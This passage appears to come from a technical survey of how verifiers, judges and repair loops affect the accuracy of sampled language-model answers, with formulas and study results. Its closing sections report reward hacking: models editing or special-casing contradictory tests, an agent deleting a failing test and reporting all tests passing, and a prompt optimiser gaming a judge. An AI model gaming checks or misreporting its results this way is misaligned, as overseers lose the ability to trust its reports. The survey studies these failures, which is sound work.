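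Suppose the reward model overrates one answer in 2,500 by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores the rest exactly. Its mean squared error, ε², is then 0.0001. With 2,500 draws, there is a 63% chance that the pool contains at least one overrated answer. If an overrated answer is chosen whenever one appears, and is truly 0.5 worse than the answer it displaces, the expected loss is about 0.32.

Drawing more samples makes it easier to find a good answer, but also easier to find an overrated one. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can achieve the best possible guarantee if n is well chosen and no good answer is too rare in the generator's output. Past a critical n, however, its performance can degrade. They found this pattern in experiments on GSM8K with several generators and an OpenAssistant reward model. A method that limits how strongly selection can favour high scores levelled off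 instead.

They also prove a limit that applies to every selection method, however much computation it uses. It depends on C, which measures how far the generator's output would have to change to match a better target. If the target is to give only correct answers, in the same proportions as the generator gives them now, C equals 1/p. For any C of at least 16 that the generator allows, there is a case in which every method falls short of the target by at least

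¼ × √(C × ε²).

With C = 100 and ε² = 0.01, the shortfall is at least 0.25. This is because, when p is 1%, the reward model could give every correct answer a score of 0 instead of 1 and still have a mean squared error of only 0.01.

These are worst cases, so a particular reward model may not fail this way. Two models with the same ε² can behave very differently, depending on whether their errors affect the highest-scoring answers or answers that are never chosen. Huang and colleagues note that squared error may not be the tightest measure, so their bounds could be too pessimistic.

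### Ranking the answers that a filter accepts

Many systems combine a pass/fail filter, which removes some answers, with a reward model, which picks the best of the rest. If the system picks at random among the answers that passed, as in Iyengar's success formula, the share of wrong answers stays at one minus the filter's precision as sampling increases. If it picks the highest-scoring answer, the share depends on how the reward model ranks the wrong answers that passed, so accuracy can fall with more sampling instead of leveling off.

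Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study this for safety filters, though the mathematics covers any pass/fail check. Let b be the probability that a draw is unsafe, passes the filter anyway, and scores above every safe answer that passes. The chance of returning an unsafe answer after N draws is then at least

1 − (1 − b)^N.

If b is 1%, the chance is about 63% with 100 draws and 99% with 500. More generally, Wachi and colleagues prove that the chance approaches 100% whenever N draws produce many unsafe accepted answers above some score level but almost never a safe one.

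Both the filter and the reward model can be very accurate on average and still fail in this way. In the simplest case, the generator has only two possible answers, both pass the filter, and the reward model scores the unsafe one slightly higher. If the unsafe answer appears once in 1,000 draws, stop-at-first-pass returns it 0.1% of the time, while best-of-n with 3,000 draws returns it 95% of the time.

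Their experiments with language models distinguished between an unsafe answer getting through the filter and that answer then outranking every safe one. Outranking became more likely as N grew, and it drove the increase in unsafe outputs. So a filter's measured false-accept rate isn't enough to judge such a system. But if safe answers dominate the highest scores, ranking removes the filter's mistakes, and more draws make the system safer.

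### When a larger pool improves selection

That favourable case may explain a finding that seems to contradict the declines. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) used Google's 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate 200 answers to each question and check each answer up to 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the answer as a theorem with a proof and looked for mistakes. The system kept the answer that passed the largest share of its checks, and if the leading answers were nearly tied, the model compared them in pairs.

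| Benchmark | One answer | Most common of 200 | Chosen by checking 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| MATH | 426 of 500 | 460 of 500 | 467 of 500 |
| LiveBench Math | 104 of 200 | 118 of 200 | 135 of 200 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 63 of 140 | 75 of 140 | 97 of 140 |

Some improvement was expected because coverage rises with the number of answers. To measure selection separately, the researchers looked only at questions for which the pool contained at least one correct answer. Accuracy on these questions rose in larger pools, although the researchers had expected it to fall because the checker had more wrong answers to reject.

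They call this "implicit scaling" and explain it by the quality of the best correct answer. A correct final answer can come with a careless argument that scores poorly with the checker. A larger pool is more likely to include a rigorous solution, which passes nearly every check. The checker's ability to judge any particular answer and its error rates on a random draw stay the same. Correct answers dominate the top of the checker's ranking, so choosing from nearer the top makes the chosen answer more likely to be correct.

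On one AIME problem, selection by score found the only correct answer among 200, while a majority vote would have chosen a wrong one. The correct answer passed 98% of its checks. The most common wrong answer appeared 124 times but passed 36% of its checks, and the highest-scoring wrong answer passed 76%.

The evidence is limited because each figure in the table comes from a single run and AIME has only 15 questions. The analysis of questions with a correct answer in the pool left out those that majority voting already got right, where a badly overrated answer could do the most harm. Some of these questions were lost on MATH, where checking without the pairwise comparisons solved 457 problems, three fewer than majority voting. The pools also stopped at 200 answers, half the size at which accuracy peaked for Cobbe and colleagues.

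Still, the two sets of results are compatible. The OpenAssistant reward model gave its highest scores to answers that resembled what people like, and these were often wrong. Gemini's repeated checks gave their highest scores to solutions with sound arguments, which were mostly right. Yano and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the upper tails of the scores of right and wrong answers. A larger pool is therefore more likely to help when the score reflects a detailed check of the reasoning than when it reflects general appeal, at least up to the pool sizes where someone has checked whether the top-scoring answers are correct.

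## Does asking again, or asking more checkers, help?

If one checker lets too many wrong answers through, an operator can require an answer to pass several checks. Suppose k checks err independently, each with the same rates τ and f. A wrong answer passes all of them with probability f^k and a correct one with probability τ^k, so

odds after k acceptances = p/(1 − p) × (τ/f)^k.

On the hard task from earlier (p = 0.01, τ = 1, f = 0.05), one check gives 17% precision, two give 80% and three give 99%. If τ were 0.9, three checks would reject 27% of correct answers, but that would mostly make the search longer.

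Checks rarely err independently. For two checks, the rule that always holds is

odds after both accept = p/(1 − p) × τ/f × τ′/f′,

where f′ is the chance that the added check accepts a wrong answer that has already passed the original one, and τ′ is the same chance for a correct answer. If the added check always repeats the original verdict, τ′ and f′ are both 1 and the odds don't change. An added check with a low false-accept rate overall can still be useless if it accepts the particular wrong answers that have already got through.

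### Repeated verdicts on the same answer

A model judge may change its verdict on the same answer from one call to the next. To describe this, Iyengar gives each answer its own probability q of passing a single call. The false-accept rate f is the average of q over wrong answers, and τ is the average over correct ones.

Repeated calls can help with one judge and not another, even when both have the same f. If every wrong answer has q = 5%, the chance that three calls all accept a given wrong answer is 0.0125%. If instead 5% of wrong answers pass every time and the rest never do, f is still 5%, but requiring a thousand calls to accept lets through as many wrong answers as requiring one.

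Many systems take a majority vote of the calls, because requiring every call to accept loses too many correct answers. Let T be the chance that a majority of k calls accepts a correct answer, and F the chance that it accepts a wrong one. At the precision ceiling, the odds of correctness are p/(1 − p) × τ/f with one call and p/(1 − p) × T/F with k calls. The extra calls therefore lower the ceiling exactly when

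F/f > T/τ,

which means that voting multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones. A vote exaggerates whatever most calls already say, so it pushes an answer with q above one half towards certain acceptance and an answer with q below one half towards certain rejection.

The next table extends two examples from Iyengar's proofs. The generator is right 40% of the time. Of its wrong answers, 60% each pass on 75% of calls, and the other 40% each pass on 5% of calls. The decisive judge always accepts 90% of the correct answers and never accepts the other 10%. The hesitant judge accepts each correct answer on 60% of calls.

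| Calls in the vote | Wrong answers accepted | Ceiling, decisive judge | Ceiling, hesitant judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 56% | 46% |
| 9 | 57% | 51% | 46% |
| Unlimited | 60% | 50% | 53% |

Both judges accept more wrong answers as the number of calls grows. The decisive judge's verdicts on correct answers never change, so extra calls only add mistakes. The hesitant judge eventually accepts every correct answer, and that gain outweighs the extra mistakes.

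Requiring all nine calls to accept raises the ceiling to 93% with the decisive judge but lowers it to 13% with the hesitant one, which accepts a correct answer nine times in a row only 1% of the time. To choose between these rules, the operator needs to know how consistent the judge's verdicts on the same answer are, as well as τ and f.

### Eight judges on mathematics and science

Iyengar tested the condition with the eight model judges described earlier, sending each call to one picked at random. The table compares a majority vote of nine calls with a single call, on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

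| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 5% more | 25% fewer |
| Correct answers accepted | 3% more | 7% more |
| Average precision ceiling | unchanged at 72% | up from 57% to 64% |
| Change in success rate | −0.3 to +0.1 points | up to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Further calls mostly confirm these answers. The judges already accepted 93% of the correct answers, so voting could do little to increase that share. The ceiling fell on 61% of the questions, although the average didn't change.

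On GPQA, voting reduced false acceptances, so many wrong answers must have had the support of fewer than half of the judges. The ceiling rose on 86% of the questions. The benefit of voting grew from 1.2 points with four answers to 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64, because success depends more on the ceiling as the number of answers grows.

A forecast based on the judges' average error rates gave a gain of 10 points on GPQA with 64 answers. This was about twice the actual gain, because the judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question. When Iyengar instead used the answers and verdicts for each calibration question, the predicted gain was 4.6 points.

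### Judges from different companies

Using judges from several companies looks like an easy way to get independent opinions. Two studies from 2026 measured how independent such judges are, using the correlation ρ between their errors. A panel of n judges with average correlation ρ has an effective size of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would be equally uncertain. It cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many judges join the panel.

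*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked judges to choose the better of two answers from RewardBench, a benchmark with known preferences.

| Panel | Judges | Correlation of errors | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
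| Hossain, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain, six frontier and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three frontier judges from different companies were the most accurate, at 91–93%, but they also shared the most errors. The odds that a single judge with 92% accuracy is right are 11.5 to 1. If a second judge with the same accuracy agrees, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the odds rise to about 19 to 1. If the two judges were independent, the odds would rise to 132 to 1.

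In Hossain and colleagues' frontier panel, judges' errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open one was only 0.07, partly because the small judges make many more mistakes. Mixing the two groups doubled the effective size of the frontier panel, but it didn't always improve the verdicts. On RewardBench, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone.

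Even when all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli defined the right answer by a vote of 100 people. But the panel's effective size was just as low on RewardBench, where the answers are less open to interpretation. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

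Both studies measure errors in choosing a label or the better answer, so they do not give the false-accept rate of a pass/fail check. Hossain and colleagues also warn that the effective size doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

### The cost of requiring every check to pass

An operator might respond to correlated checks by adding more and still requiring an answer to pass them all. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates what this would take when developers decide whether to release a model, but the mathematics also applies to answers. Its example has 100 bad candidates for every good one. Each test passes 95% of the good candidates and 30% of the bad ones, and the target is 99% precision.

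| Correlation between tests | Tests needed | Good candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

The correlation here is between hidden scores that decide whether a candidate passes, so these values can't be compared with the correlations between the judges' errors. In Pollanen's model, a candidate with a high hidden factor tends to do well on every test. Each new test therefore rejects few of the remaining bad candidates but still rejects good ones.

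A system that samples answers until one passes would need about 150 draws on average with the eight independent tests. With the 5,182 correlated tests, it would need about 1,000 draws and would run thousands of tests on the answers that pass the most tests.

The model also optimistically assumes that no bad candidate is certain to pass every test, so enough tests can reach any precision target below 100%. If all the tests share a flaw that lets some wrong answers pass, adding more tests with that flaw cannot raise precision above a certain limit.

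### One false sentence misleads the programmer and the tester

A checker can make the same mistake as the generator simply because both read the same instructions. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five code models, from DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B to GPT-4o-mini, on tasks from HumanEval+, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, a collection of newer programming problems.

The models received each task in three versions: the original, one with a harmless sentence added, and one with a false statement added. For HumanEval+ and MBPP, the false statement was that the input list was guaranteed to be sorted. The required function and the hidden tests stayed the same.

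For each version, a model wrote 64 programs. In the main experiments, a model that had read the same version then wrote tests, and the system returned the program that passed the largest share of them. The hidden tests were the oracle.

The false sentence lowered the success rate in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.4 to 13.8 percentage points. The largest loss was for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, where success fell from 85.8% to 72.0%. The fall had two parts:

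| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+ | Original task | With false sentence |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 64 programs correct | 90.5% | 84.0% |
| A correct program existed, but the system chose a wrong one | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| System returned a correct program | 85.8% | 72.0% |

Across all 11 combinations, the average loss was 8.4 points, and slightly more than half of it (4.3 points) came from choosing badly.

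The tests had become less likely to expose the mistake. On the original HumanEval+ tasks, 41% of the list inputs in the tests written by the 32-billion-parameter model were unsorted. The share fell to 22% with the false sentence and was 42% with the harmless one. In one task, the chosen program stopped examining a list at its first even number and assumed that all the later numbers were even too. None of the tests contained a list that would reveal this error, although at least one of the 64 programs was correct.

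To separate the tester's mistake from the programmer's, He and colleagues kept the same programs and removed the false sentence only from the tester's prompt. The system then missed available correct programs 2.9 to 7.9 points less often, depending on which of three models wrote the tests.

Writing more tests from the misleading prompt helped much less. Increasing the number from five to 30 left this failure rate unchanged for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HumanEval+ and lowered it by only 2.6 points on MBPP. Adding programs written from the original prompt and using a separate model to look for unjustified assumptions in the code together raised success on HumanEval+ from 77.0% to 82.4%. Adding the new programs but ranking them with the old tests gained less than one point.

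An operator couldn't copy this remedy exactly, because the researchers knew which sentence was false and could remove it. The auditing model still gained 3.4 points when it read the false sentence, but it was choosing from a pool that included programs written from the corrected prompt. The gains on LiveCodeBench were only 0 to 1.4 points.

The models are old, and newer ones may flag a suspicious instruction more often. But a program that relies on a guarantee in its instructions is arguably doing what the user asked. If the user is wrong about the input, more tests based on the same instructions may never reveal the mistake, but checking real input data or asking the user could.

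### Weighting weak checkers

A system can give more weight to better checkers instead of counting every verdict equally. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Weaver, which does this with very few labelled answers. Weaver turns each checker's score into an accept or reject vote and drops checkers that seem too unreliable. It then estimates the true- and false-accept rates of the rest from how often they agree.

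Suppose checkers i and j make independent errors once we know whether an answer is correct. The chance that both accept an answer is then

pτᵢτⱼ + (1 − p)fᵢfⱼ,

and the chance that checker i accepts is pτᵢ + (1 − p)fᵢ. The system can observe both chances without knowing which answers are correct. It estimates p from a small labelled set, about 1% of the questions, and finds the values of τ and f that best fit all the pairs.

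Weaver can then apply the odds rule once for each checker. An acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness by τ/f, and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − τ)/(1 − f). For example, a checker with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.3 triples the odds when it accepts and divides them by seven when it rejects. A checker with τ = 0.6 and f = 0.5 barely changes the odds either way.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues used a method called Weaver to combine the scores of 33 judges and reward models and choose among 100 answers to each question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Averaged over four mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks, Weaver chose a correct answer 87.7% of the time, compared with 72.2% for majority voting over the answers. On average, 91.9% of questions had at least one correct answer among the 100.

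Weaver's weak point is its assumption that the checkers are independent. If one checker is a copy of another, Weaver counts the same evidence twice, so a factor of 3 becomes 9. Shared errors can also make checkers appear more accurate than they are, because Weaver estimates their reliability from how often they agree. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the gains shrank as they added more checkers, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

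Kohli tried two other weighting methods, one of which also infers reliability from agreement. They closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. This is consistent with Weaver's success, because the success rates of Weaver's checkers differed by up to 37.5 points, so ignoring the bad ones helped a lot. Kohli's judges were all about equally accurate and often wrong together, so weighting them differently could help only a little.

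Weaver's results may also depend heavily on the setting. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, while Iyengar reports 43% on a larger set of GPQA questions with an older generator. It isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the questions, the generator or the way the scores were combined.

### Searching for errors instead of asking for a verdict

Asking the same model a different question can also provide new evidence. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, found that repeatedly asking a model whether a mathematical solution was valid soon stopped helping. More votes gave a better estimate of how likely the model was to reject each solution, but didn't help catch the errors it consistently missed.

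The OSVerify method separates finding a possible error from deciding whether it matters. A model splits the solution into smaller and smaller parts and looks for errors in each, while still having access to the whole solution. Another set of calls then classifies each proposed error as imaginary, minor or serious. The system rejects the solution if enough of these calls classify the same error as serious.

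The method is "one-sided" because it limits how many valid solutions the system may reject (keeping τ above a chosen level), then tries to reject as many invalid ones as possible (minimizing f). The table shows f for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, when it must accept at least 95% of valid solutions.

| Benchmark | f, repeated verdicts | f, OSVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam100, university competition problems | 62% | 30% |
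| Hard2Verify, competition problems | 31% | 15% |
| FirstProof-Eval, research problems | 64% | 42% |

Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds on the same solutions they used for evaluation, so the rates would probably be somewhat worse on new solutions. The method also used more computation in this comparison, but it still beat repeated verdicts on FirstProof-Eval when both had the same token budget.

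If 10% of solutions are valid, the improvement on Putnam100 raises precision from about 15% to 26%. Training the model that judges proposed errors reduced f to about 10%, which would raise precision to about 50%.

With newer models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that the researchers checked. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after corrections. The study does not report how many of the errors OSVerify proposed in these papers were false.

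A theorem by Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Evidence*, makes the difference between more checks and more independent checks precise. Let I be the information that new checks provide about the quality of the candidate answers, beyond what the system already knows, measured in nats. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and the system returns one answer, then under the paper's assumptions the new checks can improve its expected quality by at most

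√(I/2).

A call that is certain to repeat a known verdict adds no information (I = 0), so it can't help. Checks that add a total of 0.02 nats of information can improve quality by at most 0.1, whether that takes one call or a hundred. New information may not improve quality at all. For example, if all the leading answers make the same claim, checking that claim won't help the system choose between them.

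Before adding a checker, an operator can test it on labelled answers that the current checker accepts. The new checker is worth adding if it rejects many of the wrong answers and few of the right ones, even if its overall accuracy is unimpressive.

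## What changes when the generator sees the checker's verdicts?

The success formula assumes that each answer is a fresh draw from the same distribution, so on a given task the chance f that a wrong answer passes stays fixed. In checker-guided repair, the generator reads an error message, a failed test or a judge's objection and revises its answer to remove the problem. The revision may fix the error, or it may only stop the checker from objecting to it. A wrong answer revised this second way passes more often than the generator's ordinary mistakes, so f can rise during a search even though the checker hasn't changed.

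Feedback can also be very useful. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes an agent that was fixing a bug in Sphinx, a documentation tool, and first changed an unrelated part of the program. The output of a generated test contained garbled text, which led the agent to the right file. Its next patch passed both that test and the official tests, which covered a slightly different case. A new, independent attempt would not have had the test output to work from.

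Feedback from tests that an agent writes itself can be much less informative. *FeatureArc* (2026) studied coding agents that add features to a program in stages and stop when their own tests pass. About 74% of stages ended with the agent's tests passing, but only 52.7% of those also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. These figures imply that the agents' tests accepted about 77% of correct stages (τ) and 70% of incorrect ones (f), so a pass multiplies the odds of correctness by only 1.1. The high f may come less from the revisions than from a misunderstanding shared by the agent's code and tests, as in He and colleagues' experiment.

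Better tests don't remove the problem. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports an experiment that let models see the developers' own tests for a fix while revising their patches. Some final patches passed those tests but broke other features, which only tests withheld from the models revealed.

### Repair can break a correct answer

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe repair with two probabilities. A repair turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability α, and damages a right answer with probability β. If a share Q of the answers is valid and the system repairs all of them, the new share is

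Q(1 − β) + (1 − Q)α.

Gains and losses balance when Q = α/(α + β), and each round multiplies the distance from that value by 1 − α − β. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, validity moves towards 75%, so the same repairer helps a generator that starts below that level and harms one that starts above it. If half of the answers are valid at the start, two rounds raise the share to 60% and then 66%. If 90% are valid, two rounds lower it to 84% and then about 80%.

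Most systems repair only the answers that the checker rejects, which makes a large difference. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. It then rejects 9 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. If repair damages an average of 0.9 of those correct answers and fixes 2.4 of the wrong ones, the share of correct answers rises from 90% to 91.5%.

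### Acceptance can rise while validity falls

An operator usually can't observe validity, but can observe the share of current answers that the checker accepts:

acceptance = τQ + f(1 − Q) = f + (τ − f)Q.

If τ and f are constant and τ is larger than f, acceptance rises and falls with validity. Wu and colleagues write that acceptance can rise while validity falls if the checker discriminates poorly or if its error rates drift. Apart from random variation, only drift can cause this, unless the checker is worse than chance. A checker that is poor but better than chance only makes the change in acceptance smaller.

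The next table continues the example with α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, for a checker that always rejects 10% of right answers.

| | Valid | f | Accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 90% | 20% | 83% | 2% |
| After two forced repairs, same f | 80% | 20% | 76% | 5% |
| After two forced repairs, higher f | 80% | 60% | 84% | 14% |

In the second row, the operator would notice that acceptance had dropped and could stop repairing. In the third row, acceptance rises slightly while the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows from 2% to 14%. The acceptance rate is therefore a reasonable warning sign only until feedback starts to change f. A running count of tasks with at least one accepted answer is a worse warning sign, because it can never fall.

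In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a single repair had this effect. The generator correctly answered $75 to a GSM8K problem about a charge for every 10 minutes, but only four of eight calls to the judge accepted the answer. The repairer replaced it with $40, which six of the eight calls accepted. The repairer made this mistake because the researchers had given it a copy of the problem that said 17 minutes instead of 10.

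### When to stop repairing

Wu and colleagues' stopping rule, VRR-Stop, estimates the probability b that the current answer is valid. One more repair changes the expected validity by

(1 − b)α − bβ,

so the system should repair if b is below α/(α + β) and otherwise return the answer. This boundary depends only on the repairer. The checker's errors matter because they affect the estimate of b.

The system estimates b by running the checker on each answer eight times. It updates the odds after each verdict as Weaver does, treating the eight verdicts as independent. After a repair, the formula for Q gives a new starting value for b. The values of α and β come from at most 300 labelled pairs of answers, each with one answer from before repair and one from after.

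The boundary can vary a lot. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, α was 0.42 and β was 0.02 under normal conditions, so the boundary was 95%. In a stress test, α was 0.32 and β was 0.79, so it was 29%. The system should therefore repair an answer that is 60% likely to be valid under normal conditions, but return it without repair under the stress-test conditions.

The stress test was very artificial. The researchers changed a number or a condition in the repairer's copy of each problem but used the original for the checker and the final grading, so the repairer was often solving a different problem. The next table shows the share of valid final answers on GSM8K, including results for a fallback rule called VRR-Guard.

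| Generator and setting | No repair | Five forced repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, normal | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, altered problems | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-7B, altered problems | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, altered problems | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

VRR-Stop beat five forced repairs by 60.6 percentage points in the second row, the headline result. But forced repair rewrites every answer five times, even if the checker accepts it, which few operators would do with a repairer this bad. VRR-Stop beat no repair by only 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to +4.8. Its lead was 3.2 points over a simple rule that stops when most of the eight calls accept. Under normal conditions, five forced repairs beat both new rules.

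VRR-Stop failed badly with Llama-3-8B, whose judge accepted 39% of valid answers and 36% of invalid ones. The method estimates τ and f without labels by looking for two groups of answers with different acceptance rates, but here the rates were almost the same. More data made the estimate worse. The false-rejection rate was actually 61%, but the method estimated it at 27% with 120 answers and 8% with 300. The system therefore treated each rejection as strong evidence of a mistake and kept repairing answers that were mostly right.

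VRR-Guard avoids these estimates by keeping the current answer unless a new one gets at least five more votes than it, out of eight. An answer with four or more votes can therefore never be replaced. The rule is so conservative that its results are close to those for no repair. Wu and colleagues chose the margin of five after trying every margin from zero to eight on the same data, so the results may slightly overstate how well the rule works.

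Both α and β can also change from round to round. In the stress test with Qwen2.5-3B, validity under forced repair would have settled near 29% if both had stayed constant, but it fell to 12% after three rounds. Under normal conditions, α fell from about 42% in the first round to 3% in the fifth, probably because the early repairs had already fixed the easy mistakes. If β stayed at 2%, that fall in α would lower the boundary from 95% to about 62%. An operator who measures α only in the first round would therefore keep repairing for too long.

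### Guiding the search one step at a time

Feedback can also shape an answer before it is complete. A process checker scores partial answers, such as the first few steps of a calculation. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes beam search, in which the system samples several possible next steps, scores them and continues from the best ones.

An example adapted from *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows why it is attractive to let the generator see the checker's verdicts. A generator writes strings of 100 letters, where each letter is equally likely to be a, b or c, and a string is correct if it contains no c. Independent sampling produces a correct string about once in 4 × 10^17 attempts. If a process checker rejects each c as it appears, the generator can redraw just that letter, and it needs only about 150 single-letter draws to complete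 a correct string.

Small errors in the checker's scores can build up over many steps. Suppose the checker overrates every partial answer that ends in "a" by 10%. The system then picks "a" 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100 letters this adds 2.4 a's on average, about half a standard deviation. Over 10,000 letters it adds 238, nearly five standard deviations, a count that the intended mix would almost never produce. These strings are all still correct, but a checker that slightly favoured steps leading to mistakes would lower accuracy in the same way.

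In Rohatgi and colleagues' second example, each score arrives one step late. It doesn't help choose the next step, because every option gets the same score, but it does show whether the previous step was good. A system that only moves forward can't use this information.

At each point, the VGB method randomly either adds a step to a partial answer or erases the last one, with probabilities that depend on the checker's scores. If the checker overrates a partial answer, VGB reaches it too often but also backs out of it too often, and in the long run the two errors cancel. Complete answers then appear in the intended proportions, even if the scores for partial answers are imperfect.

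This guarantee depends on a reliable score for complete answers. Backtracking corrects mistakes in judging partial answers, but if the final check accepts a wrong answer, VGB will return it as often as that check allows. Erasing and rewriting steps also takes extra computation. In experiments on balanced brackets and Python test cases, VGB matched the target distribution better than simpler methods, but these tasks are far less complex than a long proof or a software project.

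*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that on GSM8K and MATH, search guided by a process checker beat independent sampling at small budgets but fell behind at larger ones. A likely reason is that the checker sometimes rejects every partial answer that could have led to a correct solution, and beam search cannot return to an answer it has discarded. Independent sampling avoids this problem because it starts each new attempt from the question.

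### Passing the tests without doing the task

So far, f has risen as a side effect of the model trying to find the right answer. A capable model can also work out what the tests require and aim to pass them without solving the problem, which is closer to adversarial Goodhart.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often models pass tests by violating their instructions. They altered the tests for tasks from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench to contradict the instructions, and told the models to follow the instructions, so any answer that passed had to violate them. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong result, it passed only 2.9%. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others more often wrote code that detected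 the test and handled it as a special case.

Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the pass rate on normal SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. It also raised the pass rate on tasks with contradictory tests, where every pass is a wrong acceptance, from 33% to 38%. If a wrong acceptance does as much harm as a correct solution does good, feedback is worthwhile unless more than about three in eight tasks have contradictory tests. The proportion is probably well below that in most projects, but a wrong acceptance may do much more harm than this assumes.

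The operator's choices had larger effects than feedback did. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% with a loose prompt and 1% with a prompt that told it to stop and report faulty tests. On the SWE-bench version, an option to hand the task to a person cut its rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced these passes to almost zero but also lowered performance on normal tasks. Making the tests read-only kept most of the normal performance and stopped models from editing the tests, but not from special-casing them. All of these models are from 2025, so the rates may be out of date, but they show that f can depend on the prompt and on access to the tests as well as on the tests themselves.

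How often a search finds a wrong answer that the checker accepts also depends on the ability of the model doing the searching. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models to write patches that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the issue. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the human fix on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. Not every difference is a mistake, but on 21.8% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5's patch behaved differently in a case that the issue described. Rajan told the models to look for these patches, so the figures show what a deliberate search can find, not how often an ordinary agent would submit such a patch.

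If an agent can edit its checker, it may weaken the checker during the search. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), an agent that was supposed to repair a failing set of tests deleted a test it couldn't fix, then reported that 100% of the remaining tests passed. A system that stops when all tests pass should therefore run a copy of the tests that the agent can't change.

A search for higher scores can find biases in a model judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote a prompt to improve a judge's scores. The system learned to start every explanation with a standard passage full of terms that the judge scored highly, which raised the scores without improving the content.

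An agent can also use a sound checker selectively. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, had an agent design prediction models and explain which data features mattered. The checker tested each claim by removing the feature and retraining the model. On a credit-scoring dataset, the checker confirmed 50% of claims from agents that could test features before committing to an explanation, compared with 40% from agents that couldn't. But on held-out data, the score for how well the explanations matched the models fell from 0.034 to 0.016. Part of this fall may come from how the score treats models with few features, and the evidence from the other five datasets was mixed.

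### Which checker errors can a generator exploit?

Experiments that use a checker's verdicts as training rewards help answer this question, because training gives a model many chances to find a weakness in the checker. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, which the review summarises, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% when all rewards were correct.

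A checker's error does far more damage if the model can trigger it reliably. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. The model must also produce the trigger by chance often enough for training to reinforce it. Some false acceptances never meet these conditions. In another experiment in the survey, flawed MBPP tests accepted wrong programs throughout training, but the share of such programs did not grow.

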